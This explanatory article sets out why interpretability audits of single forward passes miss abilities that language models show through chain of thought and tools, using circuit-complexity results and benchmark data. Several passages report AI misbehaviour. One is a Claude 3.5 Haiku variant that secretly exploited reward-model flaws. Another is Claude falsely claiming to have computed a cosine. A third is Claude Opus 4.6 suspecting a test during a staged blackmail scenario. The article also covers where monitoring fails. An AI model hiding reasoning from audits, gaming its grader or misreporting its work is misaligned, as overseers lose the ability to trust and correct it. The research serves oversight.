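# Why audits of features in a single forward pass underestimate what language models can do with chain of thought, tools and scaffolding

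## What a feature audit of one forward pass reads

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing instead of programming its behaviour line by line, so no specification lists what the finished model can do. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release, for example, has two broad ways to find out. It can give the model tasks and score the results, or it can examine the model's internals. Interpretability research takes the second approach, studying the numbers a network computes as it answers a question and the concepts those numbers encode.

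Most interpretability tools examine a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network from the input text to a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). In a single-pass feature audit, auditors try to judge what a model can do from the features, or recognisable properties, active inside it while it computes single tokens. But current models do much of their hardest work over thousands of passes, in which they write out pages of reasoning, run programs and use the results. The audit will miss abilities that arise only over many passes, so an auditor who treats its findings as a complete list of the model's abilities will underestimate the model.

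### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A forward pass begins by splitting the text into tokens and replacing each token with a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then revises these vectors in sequence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes two basic components. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position separately. Attention can draw only on the current position and earlier ones, so position 50 can use positions 1 to 50 but not position 51. Each component adds its output to the existing vector, so results accumulate at each position from layer to layer. Researchers call these intermediate vectors activations, and every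 tool described below works from them.

After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A separate, simple step called sampling uses these probabilities to draw one token. The surrounding software appends the token to the text and runs the network again, so a thousand-token answer takes a thousand passes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats the whole answer as a row of copies of one network, where each copy takes in the prompt and every token the earlier copies produced.

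The sampled token and a cache of activations from earlier positions carry over from one forward pass to the next. The token enters at the bottom, so every layer of the new pass can use it. The software keeps the cache to avoid recomputing those activations, but each layer can read only its own level of it. Layer 20 receives what earlier positions had computed by the time they reached layer 20, and that information can influence only layer 20 and above. If the model reaches an intermediate conclusion at layer 60 while processing one token, layer 5 of the next pass cannot use it unless the model has written it down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that in a transformer the written chain of thought (CoT), the text a model produces before its answer and then takes back as input, is the only route from later layers to earlier ones, which puts a formal limit on what one pass can compute.

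A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits from one forward pass to the next, whereas an activation contains thousands of numbers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that sampling is not differentiable, so training never sends gradients (the signals that adjust a network's weights) back through a token into the pass that produced it. This is one reason to expect tokens to keep roughly the meanings they have in human writing, which is why people can usually read them but need special tools to interpret activations.

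### The tools

An activation is hard to interpret directly because single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that tracks one recognisable property of the input or the computation, such as a mention of Texas.

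A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic version as an encoder, a decoder and a training objective:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the activation from one layer at one token position. The encoder weights $W_E$ and offset $b_E$ turn it into $h$, a much longer list with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative entries with zero, so each feature is either off or on with some strength. The decoder reconstructs the activation as $\hat{x}$ by adding up the columns of $W_D$, one direction per feature, weighted by the strengths in $h$, and then adding a constant $b_D$. The first term of the objective $\mathcal{L}$ penalises the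 difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. In *SAEBench*, the dictionaries for one small open model have about 4,000 to 65,000 features, with between 20 and 1,000 active at a time. A person, or more often another language model, then names each feature based on passages of text that activate it.

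Probes are simpler. A researcher collects activations from examples with and without some property (true and false statements, for instance) and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. This works well when the researcher knows in advance what to look for. But *LatentQA*, a paper on training models to answer open-ended questions about activations, starts from the premise that probes typically output a single number or token, which limits the behaviours they can capture.

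SAEs and probes say what is present, while an attribution graph also maps what influenced what. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in several steps. They train a substitute for the model's MLPs out of sparse features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest substitute has 30 million. They run a prompt and add error terms, so that on this prompt the substitute's output matches the original's exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning the record of which positions drew on which. The direct influence of one feature on another then becomes a plain product:

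$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt. The influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Finally the researchers choose an output token, keep the parts of the graph that contribute most to it and discard the rest. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. What survives can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

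The newest of the four tools, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, about 500 tokens long, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Nobody can check directly whether a description matches what an activation encodes, so training judges each description by how accurate a reconstruction it leads to, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains. The finished systems score 0.6 to 0.8 on reconstruction, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect recovery.

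These descriptions are much richer than a list of feature labels, and Anthropic used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. But they also contain invented details, such as a chronicle named in the description of a passage about Korean historical records that never mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes that recur over neighbouring tokens more than specific details. Describing every token also becomes too expensive to be practical beyond about ten thousand tokens. The verbaliser bases each description on only one activation, at one layer and one position.

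### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In the best-known success of attribution graphs, researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku finish a sentence that called for the capital of whichever state Dallas is in, and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. We can't tell which from the input and output alone.

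In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates a group of features that promote naming a capital. Together these activate features that promote the token "Austin". There is also a direct positive connection from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations are partly right.

A graph of a substitute network is only a hypothesis about the real one, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group of features that promotes naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a parallel prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for a real intermediate step, because changing the step changed the answer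 as the two-step account predicts. The model took this step within one forward pass, without writing it down.

The graph also explains only one token. If the model had gone on to write a paragraph about Austin, each further token would have needed its own graph. Later work still traces individual tokens. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the labelling of these graphs, reuses the state-capital questions on the open model Llama 3.1 8B and traces back from the five most likely next tokens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) studies written reasoning by tracing selected reasoning tokens and building up compact graphs for sentences.

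Auditors have to select which tokens to trace, because tracing a whole response would take years. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses to hard mathematics questions averaged 4,208 tokens. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from one token's graph, when the method works. Tracing every token of an average response would therefore take roughly 4,200 to 8,400 hours, or two to four working years. The method also had not been scaled that far. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists among its limitations prompts longer than about a hundred tokens and reasoning that has no single crucial token. Faster tools would reduce the time but still leave 4,208 separate graphs, and Bogdan and colleagues argue that the single pass is too fine a unit for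 models that consume their own output.

### From "no active feature" to "cannot"

The Dallas result supports the claim that the model can look up a state and then its capital without writing anything. Auditors would also like to infer that a model cannot do X because no feature for X was active. If it were valid, this inference would be very useful when X is something dangerous, such as planning a cyberattack.

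A capability is something a system can do when somebody makes a serious effort to get it done, so saying a model "cannot" do something means that it fails even with that effort. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, further training or more tokens. It often involves a scaffold, the program that feeds the model context, runs its tool calls and decides when to call it again. A capability therefore belongs to a model in a particular setup, which the user chooses. Redwood Research doesn't count the computer at the other end of a tool call as part of the AI system. That is sensible for measuring reasoning that never appears in text, but anyone asking what a person could accomplish with the model needs to include that computer.

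The inference can fail because the tool misses computation that does happen in the pass, and there is plenty of evidence that this happens. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which the pressure for sparsity leaves arbitrary gaps in what a feature covers. A feature that seems to track words starting with S, for example, may be active on 95 per cent of them and inactive on the rest, because more specific features cover those cases. Attribution graphs put anything outside the feature dictionary into error terms that nobody can interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, error terms made up almost the whole graph over the scrambled words. The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they can miss how the model reached an answer. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model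 answered B, and the graph showed features for option B but not how the model had settled on 1945. A later extension of the method includes attention patterns in the graph, which has narrowed this gap.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a miss of this sort in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly exploited supposed flaws in the reward model, the automatic grader used in its training. One supposed flaw was that the grader gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They gave automated auditors either an SAE or a natural language autoencoder, both trained on ordinary text, and asked for the root cause of the odd behaviour. The SAE surfaced features for individual quirks, including chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of exploiting the grader, and it did not reliably improve the auditors' success. With the natural language autoencoder, auditors could find the root cause even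 without access to the model's training data, which shows that the information was in the activations. The choice of layer also mattered, since natural language autoencoders trained at a later layer produced text that mentioned specific biases but never the grader.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judge that if their method found no problems, that would justify only a very modest shift away from the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. In principle, though, a larger dictionary or a better-placed reading can reveal the computations this kind of audit misses.

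The inference can also fail when the tool has missed nothing, because the computation happens outside this pass. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when asked for the cosine of a large number, sometimes claimed to have done the calculation, although the researchers found no trace of it inside the network. If there was in fact no calculation, an auditor could correctly report that the model does not compute cosines of large numbers in its activations. But if the model is connected to a program that runs code, it can write a one-line command and copy out the answer, so the combined system computes cosines very well. It would then be wrong to conclude from the auditor's accurate reading that the model cannot produce the answer, and a better SAE would not prevent that mistake because the program does the calculation.

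Written reasoning has the same effect without any outside program. The hundredth step of a long solution may depend on a result the model reached at the fortieth, or on an error it noticed at the seventieth, and neither exists while the model computes its first token. Activations sometimes represent words the model has not yet written. Lindsey and colleagues found that before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active and shaped that line. They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined. In the couplet they tested closely, steering those features changed the rhyme only when done at the line break, so an auditor reading one word later would have missed the plan. How far such features can stand in for later reasoning is an empirical question, but a planned rhyme contains much less than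 a finished proof.

Sampling forward passes is a poor substitute for reading all of them, as a test of Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates. In a staged blackmail scenario, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder to 50 random tokens from each response, and it detected this suspicion less often than a plain reading of the text did. It found no sign of the suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model had written it. Reading every token would solve that problem where the budget allows, but not the more basic problem that activations exist only for text someone has run through the model. To inspect the pass that produces the hundredth step of a solution, an auditor first needs the previous ninety-nine steps, along with the tools and prompting used to get them. If weak elicitation never produced that solution, the auditor cannot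 inspect that pass.

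## Why one pass has limited serial computation and how written tokens extend it

A model usually can't do the hundredth step of a solution in its first pass, because the pass has a fixed number of layers and each layer builds only on the ones below it. A longer prompt gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but no extra layers. The number of steps that depend on one another, however, can grow without limit as problems get larger.

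### Five cups and n shuffles

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A transformer is given a list of n shuffles, each a fixed rearrangement of the five positions, and must find the final order, which is one of 120 possibilities. If the first shuffle swaps the two leftmost cups and the second moves the last cup to the front, ABCDE becomes BACDE and then EBACD. Applying the same two shuffles in the opposite order gives AEBCD. Because the order of the shuffles matters, the transformer can't find the answer just by counting how often each one occurs, which it could do in very few layers however long the list is.

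The obvious method is to update the order once per shuffle. Each update needs the result of the one before, so a network that did one update per layer would run out of layers after a few dozen shuffles. A faster method uses the fact that any two neighbouring shuffles amount to one combined shuffle. The network could combine the list in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one shuffle is left. For n shuffles this takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so eight shuffles take three rounds and a thousand take ten. A fixed stack of layers can handle much longer lists this way, but a long enough list will still need more rounds than the layers can perform. Nobody knows a method for five cups whose number of rounds stays fixed as the list grows, and most complexity theorists believe there isn't one.

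The model can remove this difficulty by writing down the current order after each shuffle. In the next pass, it reads back that order, looks up the next shuffle and produces the new order. This takes the same few layers at shuffle 1,000 as at shuffle 1, but the model has to write out a thousand orders along the way.

### The limit on one pass

Complexity theorists study such limits with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length n, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY (which outputs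 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1), and all but NOT can take any number of inputs.

One forward pass lies in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of this research, describes the usual proof, which replaces every operation in every layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. The number of layers doesn't depend on the input length n, so the total depth doesn't either. The circuits need MAJORITY gates because attention averages over up to n positions, and averaging is a kind of counting.

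This assumes that the network stores its numbers with about log n bits, enough to represent a position or a count. With a constant number of bits, one pass can do even less. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) places such a pass in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the MAJORITY gates.

TC⁰ includes multiplication, division, sorting and the cup problem with four cups, but probably not with five. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, rely on a 1989 theorem by David Barrington, which shows that following five cups is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. That class allows depth to grow with log n but limits gates to two inputs, which is what the pairing method needs. If one pass could follow five cups through lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Nearly everyone in the field expects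 them to differ, but nobody has proved it.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found a limit that needs no unproved assumption. Their task is sequential function composition, a series of lookups in which each result determines what to look up next. They proved that a language model with L layers can't do L-sequential composition whenever

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

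where H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d the size of each head, p the number of bits of precision and n the length of the prompt. The product Hdp measures how much information a layer can bring to one position. The proof exploits this bottleneck together with the rule that positions cannot read later tokens. An earlier result, in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), had covered only a single layer.

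The inequality proves that depth matters, but it is useless for predicting a real model's failures. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that a prompt would need about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens before the inequality applied to a 28-layer model with 7 billion parameters.

### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, treat written tokens as a resource, much as computer scientists treat time or memory. Write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can solve with about t(n) written steps on inputs of length n. Then

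$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

Here TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The left-hand side means that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine using one token per machine step. Each token records what the machine did, and the transformer uses attention to retrieve what the machine wrote when it last visited its current place on the tape. The right-hand side means that a transformer with t(n) steps can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve in roughly the square of that time.

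How much a model gains therefore depends on how much it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that becomes solvable with only about log n written steps. With a number of steps proportional to n, a transformer can simulate any machine that has finitely many states, such as the 120-state machine that follows five cups. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. P is the usual formal approximation of the problems computers can solve efficiently.

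These constructions use an idealised form of attention, which weights some positions equally and ignores the rest, and a slightly altered form of normalisation. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion under different assumptions. In their model, T written steps are enough to compute anything a circuit with T gates can, even at constant precision. They also trained transformers on composing permutations and two other tasks that seem to need serial work. Fairly shallow models could do these tasks with written steps, but without them models needed great depth or failed altogether.

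More writing continues to help, at least in principle. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, published in November, prove that

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

for every ε above zero and every reasonable r(n) that is at least n. For example, some problems are solvable with about n^1.01 written steps but not with about n. The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, a classical result that sufficiently more time lets a computer solve more problems. Converting written steps to machine time and back loses a lot, so on its own this separates only t(n) steps from t(n)⁹. Le and colleagues close the gap by padding inputs with dummy symbols. If n and n^(1+ε) steps solved the same problems, then padding would show that n^(1+ε) and n^(1+2ε) steps did too. Repeating the argument would lead up to a pair of budgets already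 known to differ.

This proof doesn't depend on any conjecture about circuits. But padding works only when r(n) is at least n, so the theorem doesn't separate a model that writes nothing from one that writes n steps.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, study how short a model's chain of thought can be when it computes parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. They assume that each attention head looks at exactly one position. They show that if the chain grew more slowly than the input, fixing only some of the input bits could determine the answer, because those bits would draw the attention of every head. But parity can't be determined this way, since flipping any remaining bit changes it. So the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input, as it does in the simple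 method of writing the parity so far after each bit.

### The ceiling of a task

All these results are about what some transformer could do. He and colleagues instead take a transformer that somebody has already trained, by whatever method, and ask what it can do once its chain is gone. They call the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on a task the ceiling of the task:

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C \in \mathcal{C}_n(d,s)} \Pr_{x,r}\left[C(x,r) = y(x)\right]$$

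Here x is a random input of length n, y(x) is its correct answer and r is a string of random bits. The set 𝒞ₙ(d,s) contains the circuits with depth at most d and at most nˢ gates, all of the kinds TC⁰ allows. We have to fix d and s before letting n grow, because at any single length a big enough circuit could store the answer to every input.

If every shuffle of the cups amounts to an even number of swaps, only 60 orders are reachable, and these rearrangements form the group A5. On long random lists of such shuffles, the ceiling is 1/60, the same as guessing. With all 120 orders, the ceiling is still 1/60, but guessing gets only 1/120. A shallow circuit can do better than guessing here because it can count the odd shuffles, use that count to find which half of the orders contains the answer, and guess within that half. Restricting the task to even shuffles removes this shortcut.

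He and colleagues show that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a shallow circuit cannot do even slightly better than guessing on random lists. Their argument builds on work by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola. They start with the hardest list, insert a random shuffle and its reverse between each pair of neighbours, add one more random shuffle at each end, and merge each original shuffle with the new ones beside it. The result is indistinguishable from a random list, but anyone who knows the inserted shuffles can use the new list's answer to recover the original list's answer. If a circuit beat guessing on random lists even slightly, one could run it on many disguised copies of the hardest list and identify the right answer from the pattern of its outputs. The disguising and the tallying are both shallow, so the whole procedure would be a shallow circuit that follows five cups on every list. Barrington's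 theorem rules that out under the same assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹.

The three main theorems all follow from one lemma. If a procedure runs a transformer a fixed number of times, the whole computation is still a shallow circuit. The circuits for the separate passes can be stacked, and their depths add up to a fixed total, so no such procedure can exceed the ceiling.

The Necessity theorem covers a model whose chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, such as a row of dots or the question repeated. The model's accuracy then falls to the ceiling or below, because the deleted work can no longer affect the answer. The remaining procedure prepares the replacement text and then runs one pass, so the lemma applies. The same ceiling applies to filler tokens and to a fixed number of latent reasoning steps, in which a model feeds back a vector instead of a word.

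The Depth theorem deals with shallow attempts to write the chain itself. Let ηₙ be the average distance between the chains a model writes and the chains some shallow circuit writes, measured so that 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Then

$$\mathrm{succ}_n(\pi) - \mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) \le \eta_n$$

where succₙ(π) is the accuracy of the model π with its own chain. To prove it, swap the imitation in for the real chain. This changes the accuracy by at most ηₙ, and by Necessity the model with the imitation can't beat the ceiling. A model that always gets the even-shuffle problem right on long lists therefore has chains at a distance of nearly 59/60 from anything a shallow circuit could write. Its tokens have to build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the list.

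Locality concerns the moment when the chain ends. The model produces the final answer in one more pass, which is a shallow circuit with the question and the chain as input. So some shallow circuit can get the answer from the finished chain at least as often as the model does. By then, all the serial work has already happened in the chain. In the example, the final order is the last thing the model wrote.

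### Erasing the chain in practice

He and colleagues trained small transformers with two, four or eight layers on lists of 8 to 128 even shuffles. Four-layer models that learned to write the running order after every shuffle were right every time, at every length. When the researchers replaced the written orders with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the 0.0167 expected from guessing. Models trained on 32 shuffles with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on their chain of thought, reaching accuracies of 0.709 to 0.804 with it and at most 0.019 without it.

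Other models had to answer without writing, although during training they received the correct running order at every position. Two-layer models failed by the time lists reached 16 shuffles and four-layer models by 64, while eight-layer models still scored 0.886 at 64. Within a list, models kept track of the order for about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. One round of pairing per layer would give 4, 16 and 256. The two- and four-layer models therefore did better than simple pairing and the eight-layer models did worse, though the longest lists in this comparison had only 128 shuffles.

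They tested larger models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They let open reasoning models finish their chains of thought, replaced the text with filler and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, this lowered the accuracy of four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 0.52 to 0.60. The accuracy of the largest, Qwen3-32B, fell by 0.82 on AIME 2024 and by 0.69 on AIME 2025.

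Keeping part of the chain helped about as much as Locality would suggest. When Qwen3-32B kept the first half of its chain on AIME 2024, it solved 33 per cent of the problems, and the correct answer already appeared in that half for 38 per cent of them. Shuffling the sentences barely mattered, since the model could still find the one containing the answer, but shuffling the tokens was as bad as deleting the chain.

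### What this implies for an audit

None of these papers is about audits, so the following is an inference from their theorems. Suppose an auditor runs a model once on a long list of even shuffles, lets it write nothing, and trains a probe to read the final order from its activations. The pass and the probe are both shallow circuits, so together they are still subject to the limit, and the probe will be right about one time in 60. The same holds if the auditor uses a sparse autoencoder, which is also shallow, or runs a fixed number of passes instead of one. The model hasn't computed the final order yet, so a better dictionary wouldn't reveal it. In general, reading a constant number of passes without the chain cannot show computation that exists only across the chain.

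A natural language autoencoder's verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens, so it might work out the final order itself from an activation that only encodes the list. The auditor would then have learned something about the verbaliser but not much about the model.

Looking at the last pass is not much better. By Locality, that pass adds only shallow computation, and for the cups it only has to copy an order that the model has already written. Even a perfectly accurate attribution graph of the pass could look like the graph of a simple lookup.

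An auditor can conclude more about a model than they can observe in single passes. If an audit finds that the model can apply one shuffle to one written order, the auditor can reasonably predict that it can follow many shuffles when it is allowed to write. But the auditor then needs to know that the task breaks down into steps of this kind, which is obvious for cups but much harder to know in advance for a task like finding a flaw in a large program.

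### How far the theorems reach

The theory's main weakness is that it applies to inputs that grow without limit. Combining shuffles in pairs takes ten rounds for a thousand shuffles and twenty for a million, and current models have several dozen layers. So the theorems don't rule out a large model following any list of shuffles that fits in its prompt. If a model can't do this, the reason must be what it learned in training.

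That seems to be the reason in practice. He and colleagues gave four Qwen3 models the even-shuffle problem in words, describing an object that turns from one named orientation to another, with every rotation spelled out in the prompt. Without a usable chain of thought, no model scored above 0.03 at any length, even with only four rotations, which need two rounds of pairing. With its chain of thought, Qwen3-32B scored 0.62 on four rotations and 0.04 on sixteen, although a list of sixteen orientations would fit easily into the 2,048 tokens it had. So these models perform far below what theory permits, with or without a chain of thought.

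The researchers also ran the test on two control problems of the same size whose ceiling is 1, so a shallow circuit can solve them perfectly. Erasing the chain reduced accuracy just as much on these problems, although the researchers had expected almost no drop. The models had learned to go through the rotations one at a time and had not learned the shortcut. A large drop therefore shows that a model depends on its chain for a task, but not that the task requires one. Nor do the drops on MATH-500 and AIME show that those tasks require a chain, since nobody knows their ceilings.

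Small models gave similar results. On one control problem, models that answered without writing intermediate results got exactly a quarter of the answers right on long lists, because they had learned only half of the shortcut. Parity is in TC⁰, so a shallow circuit can compute it by counting, but Amiri and colleagues report that transformers consistently struggle to learn it on long inputs unless they write intermediate results. They explain this with earlier work showing that parity is hard to learn because changing any one bit flips the answer.

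Existence proofs about written steps have the same gap. They show that for each problem in P, some transformer can solve it with polynomially many steps, but they don't show that training will produce that transformer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) finds that rewarding correct final answers leads transformers to reason, but only with the right data.

Both the 1/60 ceiling and the claim that one pass can't do everything in P depend on separations between complexity classes that are conjectured but unproved. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that no one has even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) adds that researchers lack strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three.

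This could change quickly. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, in November 2026. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that a paper OpenAI published the same month may also contain the first lower bound for general Boolean circuits that grows faster than the input size. Checking whether a list contains duplicates would require n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive a, but independent specialists have yet to verify this. Neither result separates TC⁰ from NC¹.

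The conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ probably matters less for an audit than the facts about training. If the two classes turned out to be equal, some fixed-depth circuit could track five cups, but the Qwen3 models still couldn't track four rotations without writing intermediate tokens.

### Which benchmarks gain from written reasoning

Many useful tasks need little serial computation. He and colleagues mention Jev, a one-pass transformer that its developer, TypeSafe AI, intends for jobs such as classifying and routing requests. On tasks like these, a chain of thought may add computation without improving the answers, and an audit of single passes may miss very little of what the model can do.

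In a study published in August 2026, Kurtulush tested this on five standard benchmarks, using three models that don't reason at length unless asked. The models had to answer directly in the no-CoT condition, usually within 32 tokens, and could write up to 2,048 tokens in the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and then with written reasoning.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
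|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

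Mathematics scores rose by 54 to 68 percentage points, while scores on the two question-answering benchmarks rose by 0 to 4.6. Writing did not lower the question-answering scores, although Kurtulush had predicted, before collecting most of the data, that it would. The one clear loss was on HumanEval, where the smallest model dropped by 28.7 points, which Kurtulush does not explain. The HumanEval comparison is also harder to interpret, because a model needs up to 256 tokens to write a function, so its direct answers already contained substantial text.

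When Qwen-2.5-32B answered GSM8K problems without written reasoning, its accuracy fell as the number of calculation steps rose. It solved about 54 per cent of problems with at most three steps, 18 per cent of those with four to six, and 7 per cent of those with seven or more, though only 14 problems were that long. With written reasoning, it solved more than 91 per cent at every length. The gap between the two conditions remained at 60 to 65 percentage points on a version of the test with new names and numbers, so memorised answers don't explain it.

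This is what one would expect if the models ran out of serial steps, but it isn't proof. The models that wrote more also used more total computation, and the study couldn't separate that effect from the effect of extra serial steps. The small gains on MMLU and ARC-Challenge are also hard to interpret, because the models may have seen those questions in training and had little room to improve on ARC-Challenge.

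How much a model can do without writing also depends on its size. In Kurtulush's study, the larger Qwen model solved 40 per cent of GSM8K directly and the smaller one 23 per cent. Kurtulush and colleagues found the same pattern on MATH-500, where accuracy with the chain erased ranged from 13 to 33 per cent and was highest for the largest model. The share of problems that the models solved only with their chain was roughly constant, at 52 to 60 per cent.

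## How much reasoning fits between readable tokens

The theorems about single passes concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't establish how much a particular model can do before it writes its next readable token. Auditors can use a network's design to calculate the longest chain of dependent operations it can perform between one readable token and the next, which sets an upper limit for every model with that design. They can also measure how much current models achieve within that limit by preventing them from writing any reasoning and testing how hard a task they can still solve.

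### Counting operations instead of layers

The obvious thing to calculate is the number of layers, but "layer" has no fixed meaning. An attention layer does more work in sequence than a plain matrix multiplication, and it is unclear whether a normalisation step should count as a layer of its own. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, use circuit depth instead. Combining two numbers (by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger or smaller) costs one unit of depth, and so does applying a function such as ReLU to a single number. Adding up n numbers costs about log₂ n units, because a circuit can add them in pairs, just as it can combine shuffles in pairs. The depth of a function f is then

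$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

where C ranges over the circuits that compute f and P over the paths from an input to an output of C. The number of gates in C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the network. Without that limit, a giant lookup table would count as a shallow circuit for almost anything.

The next step is to mark certain points in the computation as readable. In an ordinary language model these are the prompt, the answer and every token of the chain of thought. For each readable point, one calculates the depth of the function that computes it from earlier readable points. The largest of these depths is the system's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations it can perform without passing through something a person can read.

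Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer has a depth of 2, because each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and then applies ReLU. The second has a depth of 4, because each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the products in two rounds (2) and applies ReLU (1). The output neuron does the same without the ReLU, so it has a depth of 3, and the network's total depth is 9.

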